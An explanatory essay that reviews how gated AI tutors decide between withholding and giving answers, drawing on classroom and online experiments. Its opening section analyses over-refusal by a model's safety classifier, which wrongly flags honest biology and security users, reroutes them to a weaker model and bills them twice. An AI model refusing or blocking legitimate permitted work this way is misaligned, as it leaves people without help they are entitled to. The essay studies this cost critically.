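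Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% after the August 2026 update. Neither figure is a false-positive rate. The launch figure covers every restricted category and includes correctly flagged sessions, and the August figure doesn't separate harmless requests that are no longer flagged from restricted requests that now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content.

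The update mostly benefits people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Dual-use biology requests still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development unless an organisation gets special access. Much of the remaining burden therefore falls on the researchers who could make the most use of the stronger model.

A false positive can also cost money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic charges separately for the fallback model's reply, so a biologist whom the classifier wrongly flags can pay for both the blocked request and the answer. Anthropic doesn't publish the false-positive rates behind this policy, but its exemption for cybersecurity suggests that the classifier wrongly flags honest security workers more often.

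### Why most flagged sessions can be honest

Even an accurate gate mostly flags honest people if attackers are rare. Let $h$ be the share of sessions that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful sessions the gate flags, and $f$ the share of honest sessions it flags. The share of flagged sessions that are harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{hc}{hc + (1-h)f}.$$

In a hypothetical set of a million sessions, 0.1% are harmful. The gate flags 99% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the rest.

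| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,940 | 949,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,940 flagged sessions, 990 are harmful, or about 2%. Catching the last ten harmful sessions would barely change this. If the developer cut false positives by 85% and still caught the same 990 harmful sessions, the harmful share would rise to about 12%.

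A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it. Sending the request to another model may be reasonable, but a developer who closed accounts after one flag would punish users for about 50 honest sessions for each harmful one.

In the same invented population, suppose a narrower safety margin would catch 95% of harmful sessions and flag 1% of honest ones. Widening it to the levels in the table catches 40 more harmful sessions and flags 39,960 more honest ones, or about 1,000 honest sessions for each additional harmful one. That may be worth it if the attackers want help with a biological weapon, especially when honest users still get an answer from a weaker model, but it clearly isn't if the only risk is that someone might learn the projection of *a* onto *b*.

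### The high-school experiment

SHAPE counts a withheld solution as a success if the student still has something to learn, but it doesn't measure whether the student then learns it. The best-known evidence on that question comes from a field experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025).

The researchers worked with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, students practised with whatever help their group had, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

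| Help during practice | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes (control) | – | – |
| GPT Base, similar to ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, which gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, and the researchers think this left them unprepared to work alone. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm. But Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* also reports that students with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than those who had used a textbook, despite far higher practice scores.

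Besides withholding answers, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its prompt, while GPT Base had to work them out and got them right only 51% of the time. Students copied its mistakes. Some of the 17% loss may therefore have come from wrong answers, which today's models would give less often. The experiment didn't include a tutor that freely gave correct answers, so it couldn't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of not withholding them.

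The experiment supports withholding answers from students who are practising something new. But GPT Tutor used only a prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a gate withholds answers better than a prompt does. It also can't show whether students who already know the material should get answers.

Students who used GPT Base wrongly thought they had learned as much as the others, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A tutor that updated its mastery state by asking students how well they understood a topic would make the same errors.

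Students given access to AI don't always do worse later without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the control group's test scores rose from 30.6% to 56.3% after one learning session, and access to AI added another 7.2 percentage points. The gains were still present a week later. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which makes the immediate gain harder to interpret.

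### Withholding answers and guiding practice

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback in an online experiment where 400 adults practised turning descriptions of fences into equations. One problem involved 1,600 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with two internal dividers, which gives 4*x* + 2*y* = 1600. After each attempt, participants got the correct equation alone, the equation with a standard explanation, an added explanation of their own error, or a conversation with a language-model tutor that asked questions and was told to withhold the answer.

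Someone who forgot the dividing fences might write 2*x* + 2*y* = 1600. A personalised explanation would point out that the equation leaves them out, whereas the tutor might ask how many fences run parallel to the sides of length *x*.

People in the tutoring group resolved 64% of their errors through the conversation. On later questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the people who got explanations, which would move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Participants also found the tutoring more interesting and less frustrating than the alternatives. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit and had expected participants to find the tutoring more burdensome.

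The explanations did not reliably help more than showing the correct equation alone. This suggests that the benefit came from having people correct their own errors, but the tutored group also spent nearly twice as long on the session, so some of their advantage could come from extra practice. A fairer test for students with limited time would give the other groups more problems until every group had spent the same time.

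The experiment applies better to the teaching branch of a gated tutor than to a tutor for everyone. Asher and colleagues screened out 470 people who could already set up a basic equation of this kind, so nearly everyone who took part had something to learn. The tutor also stepped in only after an attempt, without waiting for a request.

Students may ignore a tutor that responds only when asked. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low in 18 Tennessee middle schools, gave randomly assigned students Khan Academy with its tutor Khanmigo, set up to coach rather than give answers. Their maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same gain that earlier research found for Khan Academy without the AI. According to Asher and colleagues, students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, so a gate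 on its answers could not improve the teaching in the rest.

### When direct answers are appropriate

Zhao and colleagues cite different evidence for giving answers to students who have mastered the material, a 2013 study of deliberate practice by Mariya Pachman, John Sweller and Slava Kalyuga. The study predates language-model tutors, so it supports a solving branch only indirectly and can't show that students learn more when such a tutor answers them directly. Zhao and colleagues add that question-led tutoring on mastered material can frustrate students and take time from things they don't yet know.

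They also cite research in which students with more prior knowledge benefited more from language models, and see this as a reason to give those students more freedom. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found the opposite in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. In their experiment, 334 university students prepared for an economics test, and an AI tutor mainly helped those who had scored lower on an earlier test and reported better self-regulation.

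They also let one group use the tutor for the whole 25-minute study session and had another read only the textbook for the first ten minutes. The researchers expected the delay to help, but the group with full access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher (p = 0.066), a difference that could be due to chance. The delayed group also had less time with the tutor, and sent it a burst of long prompts as soon as it became available.

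This doesn't contradict Bastani and colleagues, because the students were trying to understand a text, not solve exercises the tutor could finish for them. But it suggests that restricting explanations is riskier than restricting solutions. SHAPE's tutoring prompt restricts both, since it also tells the model never to lecture. A student who doesn't understand projection and wants a short explanation may get another question she can't answer. A gate with a separate mode for explaining concepts could avoid this without revealing the solution to her exercise.

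### Trials that come close to a gated tutor

No published trial appears to have measured how well people learn when a gate chooses between teaching and solving. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes a gated tutor in which code reads the learner's record and limits how much help each reply can give, on an eight-step scale. The paper cites the high-school experiment as a reason to withhold answers, but it tests the tutor on scripted students, which can't learn.

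*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial with real students. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used a maths platform called NUMI, with or without an AI tutor designed to avoid direct answers. Independently of tutor access, the researchers assigned some students to a mastery rule that required three correct answers in a row before moving on. The rule controls a student's progress, not how the tutor responds, but it makes copying less useful because a student who gets one answer from the tutor still has to solve the next question.

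One week later, students took a short test. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the first type of exercise they had practised, but this difference was only marginally significant. There was essentially no difference on the corresponding material they hadn't practised. The tutor had slowed students down, although they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts.

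Delayed tests like this one matter because success during a lesson may not last. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on these tutors, concludes that they can teach under some conditions. However, it finds much less evidence of lasting learning that transfers to new problems than of good short-term performance.

The mastery rule raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points on the first exercise, but without the AI tutor it produced no clear gain on the delayed test. A gated tutor that used three correct answers as evidence of mastery might therefore give solutions to students who would no longer be able to solve the problem a week later.
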